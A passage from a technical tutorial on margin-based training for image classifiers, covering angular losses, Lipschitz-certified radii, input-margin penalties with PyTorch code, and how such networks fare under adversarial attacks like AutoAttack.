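With $m = 2$ and weight vectors 90° apart, the gap is 30°. Deng and colleagues showed the effect by training networks with two-dimensional features on photographs of eight people, with each person as a class. Plain softmax left the boundaries between neighbouring classes ambiguous, while ArcFace opened a clear gap.

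Which angular loss is used seems to matter less than using one at all. Deng and colleagues compared them on face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. On the LFW benchmark, CosFace reached 99.51% and ArcFace 99.53%. On AgeDB-30, where the two photographs may be many years apart, they reached 94.56% and 95.15%.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Towards the Largest Margins*, explain why both the weights and the features need normalising. They proved that if either can have any length, cross-entropy can approach its lowest possible value while two classes' weight vectors are at an arbitrarily small angle. Great length makes up for the small angle. When every vector has length 1, this is no longer possible, and there is a largest margin that training can aim for. With $k$ classes, and at least $k-1$ feature dimensions, the best arrangement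 spreads the weight vectors evenly and puts every feature vector exactly on its own class's weight vector. The cosine between any two classes is then $-1/(k-1)$, so every sample has a margin of

$$1 - \frac{-1}{k-1} = \frac{k}{k-1}$$

before scaling by $s$. For three classes, the weight vectors are 120° apart and the margin is 1.5. For ten classes, they are 96.4° apart and the margin is 1.11.

Zhou and colleagues also proved that, when all classes have equally many samples, CosFace and ArcFace have the same best solution as NormFace, which normalises both vectors but adds no margin. The constant $m$ therefore affects how training approaches the ideal arrangement, but not the arrangement itself. In practice, training stops well short of the ideal, and how far short depends heavily on the scale $s$. On CIFAR-10, the average margin under NormFace was 0.80 at $s = 10$ but only 0.26 at $s = 64$.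 This is probably because a cosine gap of 0.26 at $s = 64$ is already a logit margin of about 17, where cross-entropy is almost zero and a wider gap would barely reduce it.

Adding the margin to the loss as a separate term more than tripled its width at $s = 64$, from 0.26 to 0.95, but raised test accuracy only from 94.01% to 94.42%. The settings that widen the margin on one task are also a poor guide to the right settings for another. ArcFace had wider margins on CIFAR-10 at $s = 10$ than at $s = 20$. But on DukeMTMC, where the task is to find the same pedestrian in pictures from other cameras, its mean average precision (a score for the ranking of the matches) was 37.7% at $s = 10$ and 67.6% at $s = 64$. Plain cross-entropy scored 73.0%.

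The margin can also be a straight-line distance between the features and the boundary. The last layer is linear, so this distance needs no approximation. For class $c$ and rival $i$, with biases $b$, it is

$$\frac{|(w_c - w_i)^\top h + b_c - b_i|}{\|w_c - w_i\|}$$

Rescaling the last layer doesn't change this distance, but stretching the features does. Doubling every feature and the last layer's biases doubles all the logits and every distance without changing any predicted class. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2025), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, proved that training can enlarge the margin by any factor in this way. They add a second penalty on features that lie too far from the centre of their class. Stretching the features increases this penalty, so adding it rules out the shortcut.

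Normalisation and compactness act on the last hidden layer and don't limit what the earlier layers do to the image. A 30° gap between two classes does not protect the classifier if changing each pixel by one 8-bit step can rotate the feature vector by 30°. Nar and colleagues encountered this problem with differential training.

### From a logit margin to a certified radius

To turn a logit margin into a distance in the input, we need a limit on how fast the logits can change with the input. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number $L$ for which the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. For a smooth function with a single output, it is the largest gradient norm at any input (see the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026).

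The linearised distance divides the score by the slope at the sample. Dividing by the largest slope anywhere instead gives the Lipschitz bound, which is smaller and never exceeds the true distance. For $\tanh(x)$ at $x = 2$, the linearised distance was 13.6, while the boundary is only 2 away. The slope of this function is at most 1, so the Lipschitz bound is $0.964/1 = 0.964$, less than half the true distance.

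Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, apply this idea to networks with several logits. If $M$ is a sample's logit margin and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of logits, no change to the input smaller than

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the predicted class. This is a certified radius, and both the change in the input and the change in the logits are measured under $l_2$. The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the worst case. A change of size $\epsilon$ can move the list of logits by at most $L\epsilon$, and the most damaging way to spend that is to lower the true logit and raise the rival's by $L\epsilon/\sqrt{2}$ each. The gap then closes by $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$.

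If the network that produced the cat logits has $L = 10$, the certified radius is $1/14.1$, or about 0.071. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the margin to 10 and $L$ to 100, so the radius stays at 0.071.

Other norm conventions need other divisors, and mixing conventions can produce a false guarantee. Suppose the first of two logits is $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ and the second is always zero. At the point $(3, 4)$, the logit margin is 20 and the true distance to the decision boundary is 4.

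- If $L$ limits the $l_2$ change in the list of logits, it is 5 here, and the radius is $20/(5\sqrt{2}) = 2.83$.
- If $L$ limits the largest change in any single logit, it is again 5, but the divisor is $2L$ because two logits can move against each other. The radius is 2.
- If $L$ limits the difference between the true logit and each rival, it is also 5. The divisor is $L$ itself, and the radius is 4, which is exact.

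Computing the exact constant of a deep network is intractable, so Tsuzuku and colleagues bound each layer separately and multiply the results to get an upper bound for the network. For instance, three successive layers that each have a constant of 3 give a combined bound of 27. The true constant is usually much smaller, because an input change that the first layer stretches the most is rarely one that the next layers stretch the most.

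For a small network without special training, this bound gave a median certified radius of only 0.012, while DeepFool needed a median change of 0.97 to fool the same network. The researchers estimated that the bound was about 40 times larger than the network's true constant, which accounts for most of the difference.

Their training method makes the bound part of the loss. Before computing the softmax, it adds $\sqrt{2}cL$ to every logit except the true one, where $c$ is the radius the user wants. The true logit then has to exceed the others by enough to certify that radius. Scaling up the logits no longer helps, because it also raises $L$ and therefore the required margin. The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to each batch. A very large $c$ would be self-defeating, because the easiest way for the network to meet the requirement is to give the same answer for every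 input.

With this training, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, so the guarantee now covered changes larger than those that had typically fooled the original network. The bound also became much tighter, as the changes DeepFool found were only 1.72 times the certified radius. The guarantee is weaker under $l_\infty$, because small changes to every pixel add up to a large $l_2$ change, and a radius of 1.02 under $l_2$ covers only 0.036 per pixel. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that a far slower method by Kolter and Wong had certified 0.1 per pixel for more than 94% of the examples on the same network.

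They also trained a 16-layer network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and attacked it with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) method, which uses optimisation to find small $l_2$ changes to the input. The table compares this network's accuracy with that of one trained with weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights.

| Training | Unaltered images | Change of 0.2 | Change of 0.5 | Change of 1.0 |
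|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.31% | 72.38% | 20.98% | 2.02% |
| Lipschitz-margin | 96.38% | 86.90% | 55.11% | 17.69% |

The gain in accuracy under attack is large for a loss of 2 points in clean accuracy. However, the attack ran for only 100 steps without restarts, and a stronger one might lower the accuracy under attack in both rows. The proof guarantees much less robustness than the attack results suggest. The median certified radius on SVHN was about 0.029, and raising it above 0.08 on a slightly modified network reduced clean accuracy to 86%.

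### Penalising sensitivity near the samples

If a proof isn't necessary, training can discourage steep logits around the samples without bounding them everywhere. Sokolić and colleagues proposed a penalty of this kind in 2017, based on the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every input number. A common form adds the sum of the squared slopes at each training sample to the loss:

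$$\text{CE} + \lambda \, \|J(x)\|_F^2$$

Suppose a sample has a logit margin of 1 and a margin gradient of norm 10. If the penalty halves the gradient norm and the margin stays the same, the linearised distance doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but the true distance may not double. The scaling problem also occurs in reverse, since dividing every logit by 10 shrinks the Jacobian without moving the boundary. Cross-entropy counteracts this because it increases when the logits of correctly classified samples shrink.

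The full Jacobian takes a lot of computation for a network with many classes. Hoffman and colleagues estimate its size from random projections, according to Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. Khan and colleagues avoid the Jacobian by adding random noise to each training image and penalising the network if the features move by more than $L$ times the size of the noise. They do this because a safe radius of $\epsilon$ around a feature vector becomes a safe radius of $\epsilon/L$ around the image, provided the network actually satisfies the limit.

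In the experiments, $L$ was set to 0.032, but 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 exceeded it, so there is no certificate. A small $L$ also shrinks the distances between the features, and with them $\epsilon$, so the ratio doesn't grow as fast as the formula suggests. For a classifier that compares each image with one learned prototype per class, the average change that the C&W attack needed rose from 1.57 to 2.93 on MNIST, but stayed at 0.194 on CIFAR-10. With an ordinary linear last layer, clean accuracy fell by 2.66 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.01 points on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

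MaCS, from Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, combines a penalty on the logit margin with a penalty on sensitivity. If $\gamma(x)$ is the logit margin, $p(x)$ the predicted probabilities and $\tilde{x}$ a copy of the image with mild noise and blur, the loss is

$$\text{CE} + 0.1 \max(0, 1 - \gamma(x))^2 + 0.5 \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(\tilde{x})\big)$$

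The second term is a squared hinge, so a margin of 0.6 adds 0.16 to the loss before weighting. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both copies get the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ. The extra pass for the altered copy makes training take about twice as long, but the trained network takes no longer to run.

Khazem compared MaCS with plain training and mixup, using a ResNet-50 and three random seeds. The corrupted images contain non-adversarial damage such as noise, blur and simulated weather.

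| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.63% | 39.92% | 63.41% | 20.00% |
| Mixup | 89.63% | 42.68% | 66.34% | 23.23% |
| MaCS | 91.10% | 43.48% | 69.23% | 24.60% |

MaCS had the highest accuracy in 27 of 38 combinations of dataset and network. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning they were closer to how often the network was right. On CIFAR-100, the average mismatch was 3.13 percentage points for MaCS and 24.57 for plain training. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one constant after training, removes most of that advantage. It reduced the mismatch to 2.68 points for MaCS and 3.42 for plain training.

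The accuracy gains warrant caution. The baseline is weak, given that Zhou and colleagues reached 94.12% on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and a smaller ResNet-18. The margin term also contributes little by itself. On CIFAR-100 with another network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, the margin term alone raised accuracy from 75.53% to 75.89%, the consistency term alone raised it to 76.21%, and both together raised it to 77.65%.

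The evidence on the boundary is weaker still. Khazem proves that the predicted class can't change within a radius of the logit margin divided by a local Lipschitz constant, but MaCS never computes that constant. Khazem ran no adversarial attacks and instead measured how much the logits change under random noise, which mostly misses the few directions in which the boundary is close. The ratio of the margin to this sensitivity rose from 0.47 to 1.03 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. The paper also reports the same two average margins, 2.31 and 3.64, for both ConvNeXt-Tiny and ResNet-50, which suggests an error in at least one of the measurements.

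### Matching the penalty to the task

For recognising people who weren't in the training set, a margin between features is the natural choice. The finished system discards the last layer and compares the features directly, so the goal is compact, well-separated features, and an angular loss adds almost no computation to training. The same applies to other retrieval tasks, although the DukeMTMC results are a reason to include plain cross-entropy in the comparison.

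For ordinary classification, a squared hinge on the logits is easy to try because it takes only a few lines of code. It should supplement cross-entropy, with some control on the scale of the logits. Held-out accuracy is a better measure of success than the logit margin.

A user who needs a guarantee has to bound the Lipschitz constant, and Lipschitz-margin training is the only method here that does so. The guarantee is for $l_2$, and on larger networks it covers small changes and comes with noticeably lower clean accuracy. A user who wants a more distant boundary and can accept an estimate can penalise the linearised distance itself, as Elsayed and colleagues proposed. This avoids the scaling problem, but every training step needs gradients with respect to the input.

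## Writing and training an input-margin penalty

Elsayed and colleagues built their penalty on the input margin from the linearised distance, so it inherits the errors of that estimate.

### From a distance to a loss

The linearised distance is positive on both sides of the boundary. A loss has to tell a correctly classified sample from a misclassified one at the same distance, so Elsayed and colleagues give the distance a sign. For a sample $x$ with true class $y$ and a rival class $i$, it becomes

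$$d_i(x) = \frac{f_y(x) - f_i(x)}{\|\nabla_x f_y(x) - \nabla_x f_i(x)\|_q}$$

This is positive when the true class leads and negative when it trails. The penalty is a hinge with a target distance $\gamma$:

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - d_i(x)\big)$$

With a target of $\gamma = 1$ and a gradient difference of norm 1.5, a sample whose true class leads by 0.6 has a distance of $0.6/1.5 = 0.4$ and a penalty of 0.6. If the true class trails by 0.6, the distance is $-0.4$ and the penalty is 1.4, because the boundary has to move 0.4 to reach the sample and another 1 to clear it by the target distance.

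The table adds two samples with larger leads. The last two columns show how much each loss falls per unit of extra lead, for two classes and a fixed gradient norm.

| Lead of the true class | Signed distance | Penalty | Pull from the penalty | Pull from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.40 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
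| 1.6 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Cross-entropy pulls less and less as the lead grows. The penalty pulls equally hard until the sample reaches the target, then stops.

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own distance and penalty, and the loss can use either the sum of the penalties or the largest one. The cat photograph from earlier was an estimated 0.1 from the boundary with dog and 0.05 from the boundary with fox. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the two penalties are 0.1 and 0.15, so the sum is 0.25 and the maximum is 0.15. Training with the maximum mainly moves the nearest boundary, while training with the sum also moves more distant boundaries within $\gamma$.

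The penalty is then added to cross-entropy with a weight $\lambda$. With the maximum over rivals and a batch of $n$ samples, the loss is

$$\text{CE} + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{i \ne y_k} \max\big(0,\; \gamma - d_i(x_k)\big)$$

Elsayed and colleagues also impose margins at hidden layers. They treat the output $h_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ as if it were the input, take the gradient with respect to $h_\ell$, and give each layer its own target $\gamma_\ell$. They then sum the penalties over the chosen layers. Backpropagation to the input already passes through every hidden layer, so the extra gradients take little extra computation.

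But a hidden-layer margin has the same weakness as a margin between features. Training can enlarge it by stretching the layer's values, without moving the boundary further from the input.

### The linear case is a support vector machine

For a linear classifier with two classes, labels $y = \pm 1$ and score $w^\top x + b$, the linearised distance under $l_2$ is exact, and the penalty becomes

$$\max\left(0,\; \gamma - \frac{y(w^\top x + b)}{\|w\|}\right)$$

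Rescaling $w$ and $b$ together changes nothing here, so we can fix the length of $w$ at $1/\gamma$. Dividing by $\|w\|$ is then the same as multiplying by $\gamma$, and the penalty simplifies to

$$\gamma \, \max\big(0,\; 1 - y(w^\top x + b)\big)$$

Apart from the constant $\gamma$, this is the hinge loss of a soft-margin SVM. An SVM also penalizes the length of $w$, and fixing the length here serves the same purpose. A larger $\gamma$ means a shorter $w$ and therefore a wider margin, with more samples inside it.

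The red and blue dots from the first section show how strongly $\gamma$ affects which lines have zero penalty. The gap between the two circles is 8 cm wide. With a target of $\gamma = 1$ cm, every line that stays at least 1 cm from both circles has zero penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor any of these lines over the others. With $\gamma = 4$ cm, only the middle line has zero penalty, which is the line an SVM would find.

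No dot can be 50 cm from the line, so a target of 50 cm is never met. If there are as many red dots as blue ones, sliding a vertical line 1 cm to the left moves it 1 cm closer to every red dot and 1 cm further from every blue one. The total penalty stays the same, so it no longer favours the middle. If there are more blue dots than red, the total falls as the line moves towards the red ones. An overlarge target therefore makes the penalty depend on the average distance to all the samples instead of the clearance around the nearest ones.

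### Which way an update moves the boundary

For a correctly classified sample closer than $\gamma$ to the boundary, gradient descent on the penalty raises the true class's logit relative to the rival's, which should push the boundary away. The same kind of change for a misclassified sample should move the boundary towards the sample and past it. Correctly classified samples farther away than $\gamma$ don't contribute to the penalty's gradient.

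The exact gradient of the penalty depends on how the weights affect the gradient norm as well as the logits. Differentiating the norm requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory and time. Elsayed and colleagues avoid them by treating the norm as a constant during backpropagation and recomputing it on the next forward pass. On MNIST, they found little difference in performance between this shortcut and the full calculation.

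Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived the exact gradient of the true distance, which makes it possible to see what the shortcut changes. Let $\phi$ be the logit margin, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\hat{x}$ the boundary point nearest to $x$. The two gradients are

$$\text{exact: } \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \phi(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_q} \qquad \text{constant norm: } \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \phi(x)}{\|\nabla_x \phi(x)\|_q}$$

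The exact version raises the logit margin at the boundary point, which puts that point inside the true class's region and pushes the boundary beyond it. The shortcut raises the logit margin at the sample instead, which can move the boundary toward the sample.

Suppose a classifier with one input has the score $wx + b$, with $w = 1$ and $b = 1$. The boundary is at $-1$, and a sample at 3 is 4 away from it. A step of 0.1 along the constant-norm gradient raises $w$ to 1.3 and $b$ to 1.1. The sample's score rises from 4 to 5, but the boundary moves to $-0.85$ and the distance falls to 3.85. The same step along the exact gradient lowers $w$ to 0.9 and raises $b$ to 1.1, which moves the boundary to $-1.22$ and increases the distance to 4.22. Shifting the inputs so that the boundary starts at zero fixes the problem here, but there is no such simple fix for a deep network.

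Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, had earlier derived an equivalent gradient for smooth norms, which do not include $l_\infty$, and used it with the same kind of hinge on the distance found by search. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, instead wrote the perturbation as a differentiable function of the weights, so that ordinary backpropagation can run through it.

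Even an exact gradient can't help every sample at once, because all samples share the same weights. Xu and colleagues measured this for a single adversarial training update of a ResNet-18 on a batch of CIFAR-10 images. They used FAB to find the boundary point nearest each image, then calculated whether that point was moving away from the image. Among the correctly classified images with an $l_\infty$ margin below 8/255, the boundary was moving closer to about 29%, even though the update was computed on those images. The result was nearly the same whether the network had started from plain or adversarial training.

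A plain hinge does nothing to settle such conflicts in favour of the most exposed samples. An update that moves the boundary 0.2 away from one sample and 0.1 closer to another lowers the total penalty, even if the second sample was almost on the boundary. Xu and colleagues replace the hinge with a cost that gets steeper as the distance $R$ shrinks:

$$h(R) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha} e^{-\alpha R} \;\text{ for } R < r_0, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

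The slope at distance $R$ is $-e^{-\alpha R}$, so a larger $\alpha$ gives the closest samples more relative weight. With the CIFAR-10 settings of $\alpha = 3$ and $r_0 = 16/255$, a sample on the boundary counts only about 1.2 times as much as one just inside the cut-off.

### Three more shortcuts

Elsayed and colleagues restrict the penalty to a subset of rivals to save gradient computations. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) uses only the rival with the highest logit, which takes one extra gradient per image. For the cat photograph, that rival is dog, so the penalty would be 0.1 and would not account for the nearer boundary with fox.

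Adding a small constant $\epsilon$ to the gradient norm prevents division by zero, but the estimate is still unreliable where the network is flat. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, a lead of 0.6 and a gradient norm of $10^{-8}$, the estimated distance is about 594,000. The sample then gets no penalty, however close the boundary is. A large $\epsilon$ would prevent such values but would also shorten ordinary distances. In the worked example, $\epsilon = 0.5$ would reduce the distance from 0.4 to 0.3.

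If the true class trails by 0.6 in the same flat region, the penalty is about 594,000, and this one sample outweighs the rest of the batch. Elsayed and colleagues therefore clip the loss at a maximum value. A clipped sample contributes no gradient through the penalty, so only cross-entropy can move it back to the correct side of the boundary. Xu and colleagues instead limit the size of the gradient, with a threshold of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Every sample still contributes, but an extreme sample can still dominate the direction of the update.

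In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, the input-layer version with all these shortcuts takes about ten lines:

```
x.requires_grad_(True)
z = model(x)
true = z.gather(1, y[:, None]).squeeze(1)
rival = z.scatter(1, y[:, None], float("-inf")).max(dim=1).values
lead = true - rival
g, = torch.autograd.grad(lead.sum(), x, retain_graph=True)
norm = g.flatten(1).norm(p=2, dim=1)   # p=1 for l-infinity distances
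d = lead / (norm + 1e-6)
penalty = (gamma - d).clamp(min=0, max=cap)
loss = F.cross_entropy(z, y) + lam * penalty.mean()
```

The call to `autograd.grad` returns the input gradient as a constant, which implements the constant-norm shortcut. An easy mistake is to call `lead.sum().backward()` instead, which would also store a gradient for the network's weights. The next update would then use that gradient to reduce the true class's lead.

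### Cost and measured distances

Elsayed and colleagues report that their loss adds 20 to 60% to the training time, which is consistent with a rough estimate. A normal training step has a forward pass and a backward pass that takes about twice as long, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the layers' inputs. One more backward pass for the input alone adds about a third to the step's time. Searching for the boundary takes far longer, and the method of Xu and colleagues uses 20 search iterations for each batch.

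On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the images' mean distance to the boundary from about 70 to about 100. These values depend on how the pixels are scaled, so their ratio, roughly 1.4, is more informative.

The targets were much larger, between 5,000 and 20,000. At those values, practically every sample falls short of the target, so the hinge is effectively linear and rewards average distance, as it did with the 50 cm target for the dots. Raising $\gamma$ from 5,000 to 20,000 has almost no effect on the gradient unless the clipping threshold depends on $\gamma$. The increase to 100 is therefore evidence that the penalty can increase the average distance, but only weak evidence about the samples closest to the boundary.

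The estimated distance can be very inaccurate. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, compared it with the distance to boundary points that they found by numerical optimisation. They used a 12-layer network that tells ships from planes in CIFAR-10, with 200 wavelet coefficients (a compressed description of the image) as its input. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor that reached 20 or more for images further away. In other networks the estimate may be too large, as it was for the tanh curve.

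The gradient's direction was more useful than the distance computed from it. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched along that direction until the label changed, the crossing was on average only 1.06 times as far away as the nearest boundary point they had found. For 7% of the images, the search left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary. The search needs only a few forward passes per image, so using it as a check during training adds little computation.

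### Choosing the settings

The norm should match the changes the classifier has to withstand, so for small changes to every pixel, distances should be measured in $l_\infty$. It's sensible to start with the input layer alone and add hidden layers only if they improve results on held-out data, since each one adds another target to tune.

The target should be somewhat larger than the attack size. Xu and colleagues chose a cut-off of 16/255 when aiming for robustness at 8/255. Ding and colleagues also recommend a target above the attack size, and tried several because they thought the right value was hard to know in advance. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.59% with a target of 12/255, 86.56% with 20/255 and 84.36% with 32/255. Adversarial training, which requires the same robustness for every sample, fell to 10.90% at 24/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The hinge works better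 with a large target because it uses each sample's current distance from the decision boundary.

These targets are for distances found by search. Linearised distances are off by a factor of 2 to 20, which throws the target off by the same factor, so it's worth comparing the two kinds of distance on a few hundred images before choosing $\gamma$.

The right penalty weight depends on the units of the pixel values. With pixels between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 16/255$, a correctly classified sample has a penalty of at most 0.063, so $\lambda = 25$ adds at most 1.6 to its loss. With pixels between 0 and 255, the same target is 16, and the same weight could add 400. Brooks and colleagues tried weights of 10, 15, 20 and 25 on CIFAR-10 and got the best validation accuracy under attack with 25, the largest, so a larger weight might have worked better. For the exponential cost, Xu and colleagues used a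 weight of 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Starting with a few epochs of cross-entropy alone also helps. Xu and colleagues need this burn-in, which lasts 10 epochs, because their penalty applies only to correctly classified samples. The signed distance also works for misclassified samples, but so many samples are misclassified early in training that the penalty mostly duplicates cross-entropy.

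Cross-entropy on the original images should stay in the loss after the burn-in. When Ding and colleagues left it out for images the network already classified correctly, the loss became very flat around the inputs, which made the boundary hard to find with their search. They fixed this by giving cross-entropy on all the original images a third of the total weight.

### Signs of a bad choice

If the penalty stays near $\gamma$ and $\gamma$ is a realistic target, the estimated distances are close to zero. The penalty's weight may be too small, or the code may contain the `backward()` mistake. If $\gamma$ is very large, the penalty may change little even as the distances grow. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, for example, an increase in the average distance from 70 to 100 lowers the penalty only from 9,930 to 9,900. Plotting the average distance makes this increase visible. It also helps to plot the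 share of samples at the clipping threshold, because the penalty has no effect on them.

Some loss of clean accuracy is normal. Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network, an older convolutional design, that reached 89.24% without the penalty and 87.35% with it. If accuracy drops much more than this, the first thing to try is a smaller $\lambda$. Reducing $\gamma$ helps only once it is low enough for a fair share of the samples to reach it.

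The most misleading outcome is an estimated distance that keeps rising while attacks still succeed. The network of Brooks and colleagues misclassified every test image under AutoAttack, despite the penalty. You can catch this early by taking the same few hundred held-out images every few epochs, searching along the gradient direction for the point where the label changes, and comparing the distance to that point with the estimate. If the estimate doubles and the measured distance does not change, training has flattened the gradients without moving the boundary. The network should be in evaluation mode for this check, because batch normalisation places the boundary differently during training. It is a better sign if the measured distance grows with the estimate, though a stronger search may still find a nearer crossing in another direction.

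## Testing margin-trained classifiers under attack

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested their margin penalty against the attacks common at the time, and it seemed to make networks much harder to fool. Nearly all of that gain disappears under the stronger attacks developed since. The margin methods that still work against those attacks find a point on the actual boundary near each training image and adjust the network to move the boundary there away from the image.

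### The results from 2018

Elsayed and colleagues used FGSM and its iterated version, IFGSM, which takes several smaller steps and keeps the total change within the limit. They computed the altered images from the network under attack in white-box tests, and from a separate network trained with cross-entropy in black-box tests.

White-box FGSM attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.1 reduced an ImageNet network trained with cross-entropy to 33% accuracy and one trained with the margin penalty to 44%. In the black-box test, the margin-trained network kept 59% accuracy. On MNIST, black-box accuracy was 67% with cross-entropy and 90% with the best margin penalty, and on CIFAR-10 the gain was about 14 percentage points. One margin-trained MNIST network outperformed the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their penalty protects a network regardless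 of the type of attack.

The attack was probably weak, given the 33% result. The network trained with cross-entropy had no defence, and DeepFool had fooled a similar network by changing ImageNet photographs by only about 0.2% of their norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each one by 0.1 changes the image by very roughly 20%. A good attack allowed to make changes that large should have fooled the network on almost every image.

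FGSM can miss nearby boundary points because it takes a single full-length step. If the network mislabels the image only for changes between 0.02 and 0.06 in some direction, a step of 0.1 in that direction skips the whole region. IFGSM tries points along the way, but it starts at the unaltered image, so a misleading gradient there can send the whole search in the wrong direction. The black-box results are even weaker evidence about the boundary, because an image altered to fool one network may not fool another whose boundary is just as close but in a different direction.

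Ding and colleagues had already noted in their review of earlier work that methods based on a linear estimate of the margin, including this one, had not achieved strong robustness.

### The same penalty under AutoAttack

Brooks and colleagues tested the penalty again in 2025 on VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. They started with the penalty at the input layer and added parts of DyART (dynamics-aware robust training) to find out which ones improve robustness. DyART, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses the exact gradient of the distance and an exponential cost.

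The tests used two attacks, APGD-CE and AutoAttack. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack runs APGD-CE and three other attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Each row of the table except the last shows the network with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE among those trained with different settings. The last row shows the DyART network with the highest clean accuracy.

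| Training | Unaltered images | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Elsayed penalty | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, weight 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, weight 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With distances from FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB and a soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
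| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |
| DyART, best clean accuracy | 84.89% | 18.77% | 0.01% |

The linearised distance with burn-in and a heavily weighted exponential cost performs best under APGD-CE, but under AutoAttack that network classifies only about 13 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Brooks and colleagues recommend burn-in and the exponential cost for improving robustness, but for the simpler penalty they base this advice on the APGD-CE results.

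An AutoAttack accuracy of 0% means the boundary is within 8/255 of every test image the network classifies correctly. The penalty may still have moved the boundary. If the typical distance had grown from 1/255 to 5/255, an attack of size 8/255 would still succeed on every image. Attacks of several smaller sizes would reveal such a change, but the tests covered only one size.

The study tests one architecture, VGG-16, on one dataset, and includes no network with ordinary adversarial training for comparison. VGG-16 is also smaller than the networks in the original papers. The result for the Elsayed penalty is still hard to dismiss, because every version of it scored at or near zero.

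### Why the networks passed one attack and failed the others

Gradient masking is a likely reason for the high APGD-CE scores, though Brooks and colleagues don't discuss it. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks with the probabilities of the wrong classes. If the logit margin is 200, those probabilities are around $10^{-87}$. 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything much below $10^{-45}$ to zero, so the gradient becomes zero and the attack can't find a direction. If training multiplied all of a network's logits by 20, a logit margin of 10 would grow to 200, but the decision boundary wouldn't move.

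The other three attacks in AutoAttack don't depend on the scale of the logits. The first is a version of APGD whose loss is a ratio of logit differences. The second, FAB, divides a logit difference by its gradient. The third, Square, tries random changes to the input and needs no gradient.

The usual shortcut in the Elsayed penalty may well encourage large logits. Multiplying all the logits by $s$ turns the true class's lead into $s\ell$ and the gradient norm into $sn$, so the linearised distance stays at $\ell/n$. But the shortcut treats the norm as a constant, and the derivative of the distance with respect to $s$ then comes out as

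$$\frac{\ell}{sn} \quad \text{instead of } 0$$

For a correctly classified image this is positive, so each update makes the logits larger. The estimated distance doesn't grow as a result, so the penalty remains and the next update does the same. Nothing in the penalty stops this growth, though it slows as $s$ grows and weight decay works against it.

This would fit the effect of raising the weight from 25 to 1,000, which increased APGD-CE accuracy from 26.78% to 49.26% but left AutoAttack accuracy near zero. The size of the logits would show whether they caused the masking, but the paper doesn't report it. Flat regions around the images, as in the tanh example, could also make APGD-CE fail. Choosing the network with the highest APGD-CE accuracy also favours any network on which that attack fails, whatever the reason.

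Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART did so much better under AutoAttack because it follows the gradient of the margin more accurately. More accurate distances alone didn't help, since replacing the linear estimate with FAB lowered APGD-CE accuracy to 5.40%. Yan and colleagues had similarly argued in 2019 that if no gradient flows through the norm in the denominator, the penalty only enlarges a normalised logit margin, which has much less influence on the distance in input space.

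Both explanations can be true, because one is about how a network misleads an attack and the other is about how training moves the boundary. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, because DyART also differs from the version with FAB and a soft boundary in its exponential cost and penalty weight. An accurate gradient also isn't enough by itself. The DyART network with the best clean accuracy classified only 0.01% of images correctly under AutoAttack.

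### Training at the boundary

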